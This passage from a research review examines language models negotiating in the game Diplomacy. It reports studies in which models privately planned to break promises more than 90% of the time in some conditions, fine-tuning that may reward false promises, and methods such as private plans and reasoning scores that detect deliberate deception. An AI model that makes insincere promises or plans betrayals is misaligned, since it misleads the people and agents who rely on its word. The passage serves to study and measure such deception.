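where $\mathbf{m}$ is the model's profile and $\mathbf{h}$ the human one. It is zero if the model uses the tactics in the same proportions as people, even if it uses all of them twice as often. The researchers therefore also measured the ordinary straight-line distance, which would pick up that difference.

Magistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human profile. A small Llama model distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from it, especially in discussing moves and sharing information. None of the three models matched people's use of reassurance and personal thoughts. The researchers also noticed that the models sounded more certain than people, who often hedge, joke or admit that their plans may change.

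Those hedges can matter to an ally. A player who writes that a plan suits them "only for this turn" has warned their partner not to rely on it. A model that writes more confidently may raise an ally's expectations without being any more likely to meet them. Because the models wrote single replies and never gave orders, the study doesn't show whether they would have met those expectations.

The researchers also trained the models on 18,420 human messages from turns on which players had gained centres. This brought all three models closer to the human profile, but it may have taught them to make false promises. If Italy promises not to take Trieste and then takes it, Italy gains a centre, and its promise can enter the training data as an example of effective negotiation. Cicero's developers, by contrast, removed the turns that looked most deceptive from part of their training data.

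The labels don't record what players do after sending a message. "I'll support you into Munich" counts as discussing moves whether the sender gives the support, forgets it or attacks the other player instead. A program could therefore use every tactic exactly as often as people do and still be an untrustworthy ally.

### Separating the plan, the announcement and the action

Comparing the message with the order would reveal a broken promise, but not whether the sender meant the promise when making it. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues separate lies from later changes of mind by having language models write a private plan, then make a public announcement, and then act. Their six games don't include Diplomacy, but the method would fit it. The table applies the method to an example in which France tells Italy it will support an attack on Munich.

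| Private plan | France's order | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Support Italy | Supports Italy | Sincere promise, kept |
| Support Italy | Attacks Italy | Sincere promise, broken after a change of plan |
| Attack Italy | Attacks Italy | Planned deception |
| Attack Italy | Supports Italy | Insincere promise, kept anyway |

Records of messages and orders aren't enough to distinguish the second row from the third, or the first from the last. The dispute over Cicero's honesty was about the difference between the second and third rows.

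The models in the study mostly planned in advance to break their word. In the conditions with the most deception, the private plan included the deviation more than 90% of the time. But the same model could be completely honest in one game and almost always deviate in another, so a model's honesty in these games is a poor predictor of its honesty in Diplomacy.

Shi and colleagues also mixed different models in one group. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as talk without consequences, and this mismatch led to large and lasting differences in the models' results. Something similar could happen in the Diplomacy benchmark, where a tested model's reliability may depend on whether Devstral-Small takes its promises seriously.

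Duffy and colleagues already have some of the data for a similar analysis, because their players note privately whether they intend to keep their agreements. The players write this note after negotiating, so it can show that a model planned a betrayal before it gave its orders, but not that it had this plan when it made the promise. Asking for a private plan before each round of messages would provide the missing data. A written plan may not reflect everything that drives a model's choice, but it is better evidence than the message alone.

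*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) looks for signs in models' reasoning that they were aware of deceiving others. A language model read 20,428 cases in which nine models had announced one action and taken another, again in games other than Diplomacy. It scored the reasoning in each case from 1, if the player never mentioned its announcement, to 5, if the player considered, for example, whether anyone could observe the deviation. Neutral phrases such as "changing mind" earned a 3, while words such as "lie" or "betray" earned a 4. Because the scores depend partly on vocabulary, a model that planned a stab in Diplomacy in purely military language could seem less aware of what it was doing than one that called the same attack a betrayal.

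### Expert players and language models

Bakhtin and colleagues asked strong Diplomacy players to read games played by their no-press programs and judge the programs as partners. Neither Duffy and colleagues nor Li and colleagues did this with language models. Markus Zijlstra's remarks in the collection by Dharna and colleagues date from 2026 but concern Diplodocus and Cicero, two specialised programs from 2022.

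The private notes would make such a review especially useful. Experts could first read only the messages and orders, say after each turn whether they would still trust the model, and then read the notes. If the experts had lost trust in 1906, when the French army arrived in Tuscany, and an automated count had found nothing wrong until 1908, that would show a specific weakness in the count. The experts might also suspect models that had planned to keep their word, as people did when they marked so many of Cicero's messages as lies.
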